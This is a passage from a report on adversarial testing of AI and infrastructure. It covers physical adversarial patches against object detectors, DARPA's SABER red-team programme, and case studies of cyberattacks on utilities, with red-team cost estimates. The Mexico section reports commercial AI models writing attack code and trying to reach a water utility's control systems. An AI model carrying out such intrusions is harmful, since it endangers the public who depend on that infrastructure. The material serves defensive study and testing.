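Printing an adversarial patch can remove most of its effect. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that digital patches lowered detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, while printed versions lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital drop. The study attributes the difference to colour changes in printing and to small variations in what a camera records from one moment to the next, even in controlled conditions.

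Distance also weakens patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers photographed 30 kinds of patch at up to 9 metres, from angles between −90° and 90° and at five light levels. The detector's average precision rose from 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 metres, and brighter light also weakened the attacks. The tests appear to have used patches that hide people, so the figures don't transfer to a drone 60 metres above a car. They do suggest that a test at one distance in dull light is a poor basis for a general claim.

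The effectiveness of camouflage over a vehicle's whole body depends heavily on the viewing angle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested it in a driving simulator from ground level up to 60° above the horizon. The camouflage worked better from steeper angles, where the camera sees less of the tyres and other parts that the pattern doesn't cover. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) similarly found that most earlier methods were much less effective when the camera viewed the vehicle's side from ground level. If this holds outdoors, camouflage is a bigger threat to a drone looking down than to a robot on the road.

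Even the newest studies rarely test full-size vehicles outdoors. *R-PGA* (2026) used 4,320 simulated images to test each camouflage method, but its physical test used a toy car at 1:24 scale. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success in a physical test that used a few photographs of a 3D-printed car against projected backgrounds. Such tests include a real camera and real light, but no weather, vibration or long distance.

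### Attacks on a complete system

Fooling a detector in one image may have little effect on the machine that uses it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial systems and found that published attacks worked every time against certain functions but did much worse than expected overall. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign's location once they detect it, so an attack fails if it hides the sign only after the car has recognised it.

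The rest of the system can also make an attack worse. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a person at a set distance. When the person carried an umbrella with an adversarial pattern, the drone came dangerously close. They tested this in a closed loop, where the drone flew in response to what it saw and its movement changed what it saw next. A test on recorded video can't reproduce this feedback, because the recording stays the same whatever the drone does.

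The attack always brought a drone that the researchers had built, and knew completely, close enough for capture, a crash or interference with its sensors. It also worked on three consumer drones whose software they couldn't inspect, and those demonstrations ended in captures or crashes. This is much stronger evidence than a lower score on an image, because the complete product failed. But the drones were small, relied on cameras and followed people within about 20 metres. A military drone that flies higher and compares several sensors might not fail in the same way.

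### SABER, a red team for military vehicles

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme to run such tests on military systems. Its premise, according to DARPA's *SABER*, is that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations of attacks were done in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. An enemy may not be able to do either, but could combine several kinds of attack.

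In a presentation for possible contractors, the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, lists four families of attack:

- Physical attacks change objects or surroundings, as a patch does.
- Adversarial AI attacks include evasion and data poisoning.
- Cyber attacks break into the computers and networks that store or carry the data.
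- Electronic warfare jams or falsifies the signals that a vehicle's sensors and radios receive.

The red team can combine these, for example by breaking into a network to corrupt a model's training images. SABER counts only effects on the AI. Testers have long known how to look for ordinary cyber weaknesses in weapon systems, and SABER leaves those to other programmes. It also leaves out generative AI and concentrates on models that classify what sensors detect.

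Contractors on the red team develop attacks, and one contractor combines them into a shared toolkit. A government team plans the tactics and uses the toolkit to carry out the attacks. The blue teams supply existing vehicles and help to run the experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will get four levels of access to its target (white box, grey box, black box and hidden box). Comparing results across these levels could show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge, which laboratory studies often assume the attacker has.

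The first exercise tests a self-driving ground vehicle on rough terrain. The blue team tries to raise its average speed, and the red team tries to lower it. The second tests a drone that flies reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control, and is scored mainly on how often the drone completes them. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, because a pattern that fools the ground vehicle's camera may not affect its lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

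The ground exercise and the drone exercise that follows it each last nine months, with experiments of at least seven days at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning beforehand and a short final stage for writing up the lessons, for a total of 24 months. DARPA expected to start in early November 2025. On that schedule, the ground exercise would end around the beginning of December 2026 and the drone exercise about nine months later.

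To score the red team, Bastian combines three quantities:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*𝒸*C*)

Here *P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *θ* sum to one. A more effective red team has a higher *R*. Compared with the first experiment, the programme aims to raise *R* by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

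Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, so *P* is 0.6, and that *T* and *C* are both 0.5. With equal weights, *R* is about 1.88. If the red team then finds a cheaper way to achieve the same effect, and *C* falls to 0.2, *R* rises to 2.31. This 23% improvement is enough to meet the target for the third experiment, although the vehicle is no slower. Cheap attacks matter because more enemies can afford them, but a commander would need to see the three quantities separately.

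For the drone version of the score, the presentation pairs the mission success rate with the mission failure rate. If testers divided failures under attack by normal successes, a red team that caused more failures would get a higher *P* and so a lower *R*. Testers could avoid this by dividing the success rate under attack by the normal success rate.

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with these techniques and tools can assess military AI better than a team without them. A rising score wouldn't prove this, because the team also becomes more familiar with the vehicle over nine months. DARPA could separate the two effects by giving a second team the same time with the vehicle but not the new tools. Moving to a drone halfway through is a partial check, since the red team then faces an unfamiliar target.

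No results from the exercises appear to be public. Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced in May 2026 that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for the programme and take part in field tests, but it reported no findings. Outsiders may never see the most important findings, because participants need at least a Secret clearance and DARPA has to approve anything they want to publish. The programme also doesn't cover making the vehicles more robust. The red team will give the blue teams feedback, but SABER isn't designed to measure whether their repairs work.

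### What US policy asks of testers

The Pentagon separates developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix problems while they build a system, from operational testing, which checks whether troops can carry out missions with it in realistic conditions. Its operational test office, DOT&E, has a separate manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The main guidance for developmental testing is the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, which the Pentagon published in February 2025.

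According to the guidebook, testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively. Small changes in input can alter a model's output, and a vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no simple meaning, so results from particular tests are hard to generalise. The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early, examine the training data and the model as well as the finished system, and help write testable requirements. "The drone shall recognise vehicles reliably" is too vague to test. "The drone shall find 90% of lorries from 60 metres in daylight, with or without a patch on the roof" might be testable if the testers also agree on which patches to use.

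It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system obeys a stated rule. They are probably more useful for checking limits on a system's behaviour than for checking its recognition of objects. Engineers may be able to prove that a drone's flight controller never takes it outside a permitted area, whatever the vision model outputs, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a lorry to check the vision model against.

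For cybersecurity, the Pentagon has an established sequence that shows when adversarial tests should happen. Bastian sets out its six phases:

1. Testers work out the system's security requirements.
2. They identify the places where an attacker could get at it.
3. They look for vulnerabilities in cooperation with the developers.
4. They attack the system as an adversary would, while it is still in development.
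5. In operational testing, they again look for vulnerabilities cooperatively.
6. They carry out a full adversarial assessment.

According to his presentation, no equivalent sequence of tests existed in March 2025 for attacks on AI, and SABER is meant to help create one. The same order makes sense for AI because a cooperative test can find obvious weaknesses cheaply, and the adversarial test can then show whether an attacker without the developers' help could exploit those that remain. If the first adversarial test came just before the system entered service, there would be little time to retrain a model that failed.

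The measures should change between the phases. In early tests, testers can count a model's mistakes in a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's outputs with the correct answers. Later, they need measures of mission performance, such as SABER's average speed and success rate. A drone that misses a lorry in half of its video frames may still find it on every flight, because it needs only a few good frames.

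A model update puts all earlier results in doubt. The guidebook warns that AI systems change configuration quickly and recommends continuing validation after they enter service. Testers can start by running the updated model on video from earlier field tests, with and without adversarial patches, which costs very little. If the new model misses objects that the old one found, they have caught the problem without a flight. If it does well, they still need some new flights, because an attacker could optimise a new patch against the updated model, and a drone that reacts differently will fly differently and its camera will record scenes that aren't in the old video.

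RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the UK Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI could affect escalation, trust and the ability to tell who was responsible. These effects give testers a reason to examine more than missed targets. For example, if operators can't tell an attack from an ordinary fault, a commander may blame the wrong country. A red team could test this by mixing attacks with genuine faults and asking operators to identify which were which.

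### A few real flights or many simulated ones

Field trials are realistic but provide few runs. A drone that fails one mission in four under attack would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Testers would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, and that result would apply only to the conditions they flew in.

The number of conditions grows quickly. Three heights, three viewing angles, two kinds of light, and parked or moving targets make 36 combinations. Testing one attack on one version of the model, with ten flights for each combination, would take 360 flights, or more than 50 a day in a seven-day experiment.

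A simulator can run all 360 overnight, but the testers then have to show that its results match reality. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) made one of the best attempts to check this. They photographed real scenes, reconstructed them in three dimensions, and added a patch that they could view from any position. They also stuck the printed patch on the real objects and took matching photographs, averaging about 305 per scene across seven scenes. The table compares how often the patch fooled the model in the photographs, in the reconstruction, and in a simpler simulation that pasted a flat image of the patch onto the scene.

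| Condition | Photographs | Reconstruction | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All views | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| Closer than 1 m, more than 45° off centre | 0.2% | 0% | 60% |
| 3 m or more, less than 15° off centre | 25% | 42% | 14% |

The reconstruction looks almost perfect overall because errors in different conditions partly cancelled out. It overestimated the patch's success rate by 17 percentage points for distant views from nearly straight ahead. The pasted patch greatly overestimated success in close views from the side, where a real patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang therefore limited their later experiments to near and medium distances. They tested objects such as road signs, a laptop and a book, so anyone simulating a drone at 60 metres would need to check the method's accuracy separately.

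More simulated runs can't remove an error like this. If the true success rate is 25% and the simulator gives 42%, a million runs will still give about 42%. An estimate from six independent field flights would typically be off by about 18 points, roughly as much as the simulator's. Six flights are therefore about as good as any number of simulated ones for estimating that particular rate, which is an argument for paying for flights even when the simulator is nearly free.

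The simulator is more useful for choosing which conditions to test in flight. The patch became less effective beyond 3 metres in both the reconstruction and the photographs, so the reconstruction got the direction of the change right, though not its size. A red team could simulate all 36 combinations and fly mainly in the few that look worst for the drone. It should also fly in some combinations chosen at random, because otherwise it would never check the conditions that the simulator wrongly rates as safe.

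Testers should write down the simulator's predictions before the flights. If the results disagree with the predictions, they can correct the simulator, but they then need new flights to check the correction, because a simulator adjusted to match twenty flights may still be wrong about the next one.

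## How exercises compare with real attacks

Real attackers have no white cell and no list of excluded systems, so their attacks are a useful check on how realistic exercises are.

The best-known early cases are two attacks on Ukraine's power grid, neither of which relied on AI. In December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of three electricity distribution companies opened breakers remotely and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that linked substations to the control rooms. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, malware that could send its own commands to breakers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

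### An AI-assisted intrusion in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to break into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security, which investigated the campaign, asked the industrial security company Dragos to help with one target, a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* summarises the company's analysis of more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts written by AI.

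The attacker got into the utility's office network in January, but the summary does not say how. Anthropic's Claude then did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program and revised it whenever something failed. Within hours of gaining access to the office network, it also identified a server connecting that network to the industrial systems, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems.

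The server's login page required only a password. Claude tried to guess it with a large automated attack, which failed. Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had breached the OT network, so there was no physical effect to recover from. The files came mainly from the attacker's side, so they contain little about what the utility's staff noticed.

Dragos calls the route into the industrial systems "viable", which seems too strong because the attempt to use it failed. But the attacker failed only to guess one password in one round of attempts, which doesn't show that the controls behind it were secure. A newer model might also get further. Later models took over entire simulated office networks in AISI's tests, and Booz Allen's AI attacker achieved all its objectives on an industrial testbed.

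According to Dragos, AI reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed but didn't supply any new industrial attack methods. The company concludes that plants need monitoring inside their control networks as well as barriers around them. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the advice is reasonable for a utility where only a password separates the office network from the pump controls.

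### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturer. The national incident response team, CERT Polska, investigated.

Each of the 30 wind and solar farms attacked had a remote-access device that anyone on the internet could reach and that didn't require a second login factor, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Much of the equipment behind it still had default passwords. The attacker corrupted or erased the software on controllers, and the grid operators lost remote contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attacker had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all the farms would not have destabilised the grid.

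Some operator workstations did not use the default password. The attacker tried to break into them and failed, and they survived. This is unusually good evidence for changing default passwords, because the attacker and the campaign were the same as for the workstations that kept the default.

The larger heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, had shown signs of an intruder since March, and its endpoint protection had detected a probable attempt to steal passwords. CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same intruder carried out the December attack. On the day of the attack, a program designed to destroy files started on more than 100 machines. Antivirus software missed it, but the endpoint protection stopped it when it began to alter decoy files. A modified version also failed, but the attacker used another method to overwrite data on server disks.

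The smaller heat plant serves the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened there, and published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* in August 2026. According to the analysis, the attack started at a wind farm, from which the attacker entered a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. A misconfiguration let any device on this network contact any other, including a controller at the heat plant that had a default password.

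The attacker explored the plant's network from 18 December, then on 29 December stopped several controllers and locked staff out of them, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Maintenance was under way, so the staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake. They reset the controllers and reloaded backups. The outage was short, though CERT Polska doesn't give its exact length, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

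The staff began this work at about 7:30, but the attacker remained active until about 10:10. Nobody had contained the intrusion, so the attacker could have tried to undo the repairs. This plant would have scored well in an exercise that measured only the time to restore, even though its staff hadn't realised they were under attack. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, which made the investigation harder.

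AI played a small part in the Polish attacks. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote much of the file-destroying script used against the manufacturer, partly because the script's comments made no sense. The generated function seems meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack. CERT Polska links the attackers' servers and routers to Static Tundra, a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* identifies that group as Sandworm, which is linked to Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska found similarities to Sandworm's tools but considered them too general to establish who was responsible.

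This dispute matters for adversary emulation. If CERT Polska is right, this was Static Tundra's first publicly described destructive attack, and a red team that had copied the group's known behaviour would probably have stolen information and left the controllers intact.

### American waterworks and a British power plant

The 2026 attacks on US water utilities were simpler, but some affected customers. Attackers had already been targeting controllers in several sectors. The FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) attributes disruptions since at least March to a group affiliated with Iran. The group reached controllers over the internet, altered their programs, and falsified data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning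 operators.

In a new wave of attacks that began in late July, the attackers again reached controllers exposed to the internet, but this time they changed passwords and network addresses so that operators lost contact with the equipment. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents from 27 July, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure (FBI and EPA, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, 2026). Some utilities had to issue boil-water notices or run equipment by hand for a sustained period (CISA, 2026). Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, which was published by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

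The number of victims is uncertain. More than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota, where the city of Braham's treatment plant temporarily went offline, according to ES&E Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities*. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for its higher count of states. CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), but that figure counts targets, not outages.

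The FBI and EPA did not name an attacker for the July wave. CISA had not named one by late August either, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reported that US officials suspected Iranian hackers, but that investigators were also considering whether someone had disguised their identity. The agencies' alerts do not mention any use of AI or give recovery times. The FBI and EPA say the severity depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

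Also in July, a small gas-fired power plant in the UK reportedly went offline for four days. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites the Telegraph's sources for both the length of the outage and the suspected link to Iran. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but didn't name it. *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it is believed to be the first attack of its kind in the UK. The wider electricity supply was unaffected.

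No one has published details of the entry route, the defenders' first warning or any use of AI. Without these details, it's hard to judge whether four days was slow. The attackers might have damaged equipment, or the engineers might have spent most of the time checking that it was safe to restart.

### Exercises and incidents side by side

| | Typical exercise | Mexico | Poland | US water, from late July 2026 | UK plant |
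|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | Phishing, an exposed server, or access that planners provide | Office network, by an undisclosed route | Exposed remote access, then a shared mobile network to reach the smaller plant | Controllers exposed to the internet, often through modems | Unpublished |
| **Attacker skill** | Ranges from common methods to expert knowledge of the plant | No sign of industrial expertise, which AI partly supplied | Patient and capable, with some mistakes | Simple changes were enough | Unknown |
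| **Duration** | Two days to about three months, occasionally longer | Weeks | 11 days at the smaller plant, possibly nine months at the larger | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| **Defender response** | Trained staff, who often know the dates | Unknown | Software blocked the file-destroying program at one plant; staff at the other blamed a contractor | Some utilities switched to manual operation | Incident reported to the NCSC |
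| **Recovery** | Organisers reset the system, or the exercise ends first | No physical outage | Short at the smaller plant, unpublished for the farms | Sustained manual operation at some utilities | Reportedly four days |

Exercises have found much the same basic weaknesses that real attackers used. CISA's red teams got into well-run organisations through unpatched servers and badly protected passwords, and separation between networks failed in both the exercises and the real attacks. An organisation that had fixed only what its red team found would have been better protected against most of these attacks.

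The scope of an exercise can still exclude the weak point. The FBI and EPA list private mobile networks among the ways to isolate modems, yet the Polish attacker got into the smaller plant through one. The advice isn't necessarily wrong, because the network would have been much safer if it had been configured to stop its devices from contacting one another. But CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the misconfiguration as common in Poland and, to the team's knowledge, widespread elsewhere. CERT Polska recommends including private mobile networks in red-team exercises.

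Fernhollow's scope didn't include any modem that a pump supplier might have installed years ago. CISA warns that such modems may be undocumented and that routine scans can miss them. To find one, someone would have to visit all twelve pumping stations and look inside the cabinets.

Exercises are less realistic about scale. The Polish and Minnesota attacks each hit about 30 sites at nearly the same time. GridEx involves hundreds of organisations, but its attack is simulated, and red teams that attack real equipment usually work at only one site. The FBI and EPA found that several victims had similar network setups supplied by outside companies, which may have let attackers reuse an attack that had worked. Those victims might then all need help from the same contractor at once.

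Suppose Fernhollow's engineers need three hours to reload and check one controller. An exercise at a pumping station with one controller would record a three-hour recovery. If an attacker locked all forty controllers, the work would take 120 hours. Two engineers each working ten hours a day would need six days, or longer if any backups were faulty. If the attacker had destroyed the controllers, Fernhollow would also need spares, which could take weeks to arrive.

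Red teams rarely destroy equipment, so defenders get little practice in working without it. They also get little practice in investigating after an attacker has erased the evidence, because a red team gives them its complete log. In Poland, the attacker ruined the controller it had used to enter the smaller plant, and laboratory staff couldn't recover any data from it.

Safety rules also tend to prevent exercises from reproducing the timing of the Polish attack. Fernhollow forbids testing during storms and peak demand, when losing a heating plant or a pumping station would do the most harm. It could keep that rule for live equipment and simulate a winter storm on the testbed, with half the repair crews unable to get through the snow.

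### What the incident record leaves out

Only a few public incidents have had physical effects, and they differ too much to average. The figure of four days from a small British generator, for example, can't be used to estimate how long Fernhollow would be without water. Most of the incidents also occurred at small or poorly protected sites, so they provide little evidence of how a well-defended plant would do against a determined attacker.

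Many incidents probably never become public. BusinessToday's *Landmark hit* cites a government source as saying that the British plant was far below the size at which generators must legally report cyber activity. The operator of the smaller Polish plant reported its outage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. Without them, the shutdown might have been blamed on a contractor's mistake and never reported as an attack.

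Companies investigate some real attacks and choose what to publish. Their technical findings can be sound, but a security company has more reason to publicise an alarming intrusion than a dull one. Government agencies may withhold details that would help another attacker or embarrass a victim.

Failed attacks leave the largest gap in the public record. If attackers tried 1,000 utilities, they might give up on 900 after finding no exposed equipment, fail at a login page at another 80, and disrupt the remaining 20. The public might hear about only those 20, and would learn which weaknesses the attackers used but not how often good passwords had stopped them. The Mexican case is a rare exception, which became public because investigators recovered material from a much larger campaign. In an exercise, by contrast, the red team can record every attempt, including the ones it abandons.

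No public incident yet appears to show an attacker evading, poisoning or misleading the AI component of a plant or its defences. AI helped the attackers in Mexico and Poland, but the published accounts describe no attack on a learned detector or an operator assistant. Attackers may not have needed to target AI while default passwords still worked, and many of the affected sites may not have had any such AI. The lack of reported cases is also weak evidence of safety, because a detector that has been evaded raises no alarm, and staff might blame bad readings on a worn sensor.

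The closest precedent is the Iranian-affiliated campaign, in which attackers falsified operators' displays and disabled alarms. A detector that used the same falsified data could have been deceived too, even if the attackers didn't know it existed.

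## What red teaming costs and who can supply it

Searching Fernhollow's twelve pumping stations for forgotten modems might take two people a week, and the utility would pay for it from the same budget as the next red-team exercise. Besides the red team's fee, that exercise requires the utility to pay for preparation, a test range or spare equipment, the defenders' time, triage, repair and retesting.

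### What each part costs

Preparing a red-team test is mostly skilled labour. In a TIBER test, the intelligence work and attack planning take six to nine weeks before the attacks begin. Inventing new attacks costs more. For example, Kitware's contract to develop physical attacks for SABER is worth $4 million over two years.

A range can cost far more than the attacks run on it. DARPA gave Lockheed Martin $10.8 million for a single phase of developing the US National Cyber Range, in which the company would operate and test a prototype, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Moves Forward On Development Of National Cyber Range*. AISI's Zero Energy range is much smaller, but it still took experts five months to build. Ranges also go out of date. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wants more money for networks that resemble real targets and for ranges that can generate both ordinary and malicious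 traffic, according to its fiscal 2025 resource review, *Test and Evaluation Resources*.

How long a red team spends attacking depends on how patient an attacker it is imitating. One of the Pentagon's long operations occupied three red teams for about six months. If each team had five people, that was about 90 person-months of skilled work, compared with 7.5 for a two-week exercise with the same teams.

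The defenders' time is easy to leave out of a budget because they are already on the payroll. Locked Shields 2026 had more than 4,000 participants for two days, or about 8,000 person-days, including the attackers and organisers. By TENEX's own estimate, investigating Armadin's three-day automated attack by hand would have taken 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one analyst.

Triage, repair and retesting have the fewest published prices. Their cost depends heavily on when someone finds the flaw, and DOT&E says cyber vulnerabilities are much cheaper to fix early in a system's development. At Fernhollow, a separate sensor feed for the anomaly detector would have been one more item in the purchase contract, but adding it now requires new cables, a planned outage and another test.

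### Too few skilled attackers

The Pentagon has been short of red-team staff for years. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 described its red teams as "stretched thin by high demand". The teams lacked the people and resources to routinely imitate a sophisticated state attacker, and DOT&E wanted automation to ease their workload (Breaking Defense, 2022). A year later, DOT&E called the shortfalls persistent.

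By fiscal 2023, the teams had lost many of their experienced operators to the private sector, which offered salaries and opportunities that the military couldn't match. DOT&E expected the recovery to take many years and much more money. It started a project to automate some of the work and drew on a pool of experts from national laboratories, universities and industry. This pool helped test the F-35 fighter, industrial control systems and other specialised targets, and demand for it grew too.

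The shortage has also changed because there are now more kinds of system to attack. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI. In its fiscal 2025 review, DOT&E still wanted more red teams and expertise in cloud systems, unusual network protocols, radio links, and AI for both attack and defence. US Cyber Command's cyber tools also need a regular test schedule and better test infrastructure, and DOT&E did not have enough data to judge whether those tools would keep working under attack.

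The office depends on red teams, so it will naturally ask for more of them. Its 2023 and 2025 statements give no headcounts, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortage is. But its complaint about the loss of experienced staff is specific and plausible.

The shortage of experts is also hard to fix quickly. Suppose a team needs ten experts, 20% of them leave each year, and training a replacement takes five years. If trainees leave at the same rate, only about a third finish (0.8⁵), so the team has to recruit about six people a year to replace the two experts it loses. If only 10% of experts and trainees left each year, it would need fewer than two recruits a year. Spending money on keeping staff may therefore be more effective than spending it on hiring.

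### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any work the law didn't require. The table shows the office's authorised civilian posts, as reported in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It combines the four areas that oversee weapons (air, naval, space and land).

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
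|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Four warfare areas | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The usual summary, that the office shrank from 126 posts to 30, leaves out a later partial recovery. GAO's table shows 45 posts by January 2026, when the Cyber Assessment Program had regained nearly all of its posts. The figure of 126 comes from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, which adds that 20 of those posts were vacant. GAO's table accounts for only 89 of the 126, so the other 37 were presumably in parts of the office that it doesn't list.

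The cuts reduced the number of people who decide what to test and who judge the results. None of these posts is for a red-team attacker, because the armed services supply the teams.

The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell by 35%, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some removals probably did no harm. Breaking Defense reports that the military had cancelled or merged some of the programmes, while DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight.

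Each person has more to do, even with the shorter list. The four warfare areas had about four programmes per post before the cuts, ten immediately afterward and six by January. This measure is rough because programmes differ greatly in size and the table leaves out military staff and contractors.

Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that weapons with undocumented problems were now more likely to reach troops. They have an interest in saying so, but other effects don't depend on their opinion. For example, stopping work on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO also acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes.

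Hegseth argued for the cuts by saying that the office did redundant work and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Members of Congress who opposed the cuts wrote to him that the Pentagon had given no justification for the reorganisation by May 2026 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). In June, DOT&E was still analysing whether its staff matched its workload.

According to the letter, the office's public annual reports had also disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. Most of the public evidence on red-team attacks against US military networks comes from those reports, so without them outsiders could no longer tell whether the defences were improving.

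The Pentagon programmes that are bought fastest get the least oversight. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to examine more of the programmes that use a fast-track purchasing route. By February 2026, its list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### CISA's red teams

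CISA also lost red-team capacity in early 2025, but how much is disputed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quotes a post by Christopher Chenoweth, a penetration tester who worked at CISA under contract. He wrote that the government had cut his entire red team and its support staff, more than 100 people, and then a second team the following Wednesday. CISA replied that its red team was still fully operational and that it had ended contracts to remove duplication, according to HSToday's *CISA Clarifies Red Team Status Amid Contract Termination Reports*.

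Both accounts could be true, since CISA could have kept a working core team while losing most of its contractors. To find out how much capacity it lost, someone would have to compare the number of assessments it completed before and after the cuts.

The rest of the agency shrank as well. About 774 employees accepted buyouts in 2025, and more layoffs followed in October, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). CISA also cut contracts for threat hunting, in which analysts search networks for intruders who have evaded the alarms. Before these cuts, the agency had added more than 2,200 people between July 2021 and January 2025. The attacks on water utilities in the summer of 2026 showed that the need for its help hasn't fallen.

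FedTech's *Choosing the Right Red Team Partner* (2025) describes federal agencies looking for private red teams to replace CISA's. FedTech is a vendor's magazine, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise that need. Some former CISA staff may now work for those private teams. If so, the country still has their skills, but a water company has to pay commercial rates for them.

The wider shortage predates these cuts. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (January 2025) found that none of the five federal departments examined had evaluated whether its efforts to fix staffing problems were working.

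### The cost of a successful attack

If skilled attackers are scarce, cheap AI attackers could help a great deal. A fair price comparison has to count failed runs. Suppose each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If a run fails, the tester is back at the start, so the expected cost of the first success, *E*, is

*E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = *c* / *p*.

The cost per success is the cost per run divided by the success rate, assuming that runs are independent and that failed runs don't alert anyone. The table applies this formula to AISI's ranges.

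| Range and model | Cost per run | Runs that succeeded | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | $429 | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, first version | $85 (assumed) | 3 of 10 | $283 |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, later version | $85 (assumed) | 6 of 10 | $142 |

The $85 is the cost of a full-length run with an older Claude model, and Mythos Preview may well cost more. The Zero Energy prices are medians, but the formula needs averages, which would be higher if a few runs were very expensive. Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate: three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the $283 could be anything from $130 to nearly $1,300.

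AISI estimates that the attack on The Last Ones would take people 20 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, a consultant would cost $3,000 per successful attack, or more if she sometimes failed. With a 30% success rate, the agent costs less per success as long as a run costs less than $900. It would therefore still be cheaper if a run cost several times the assumed price.

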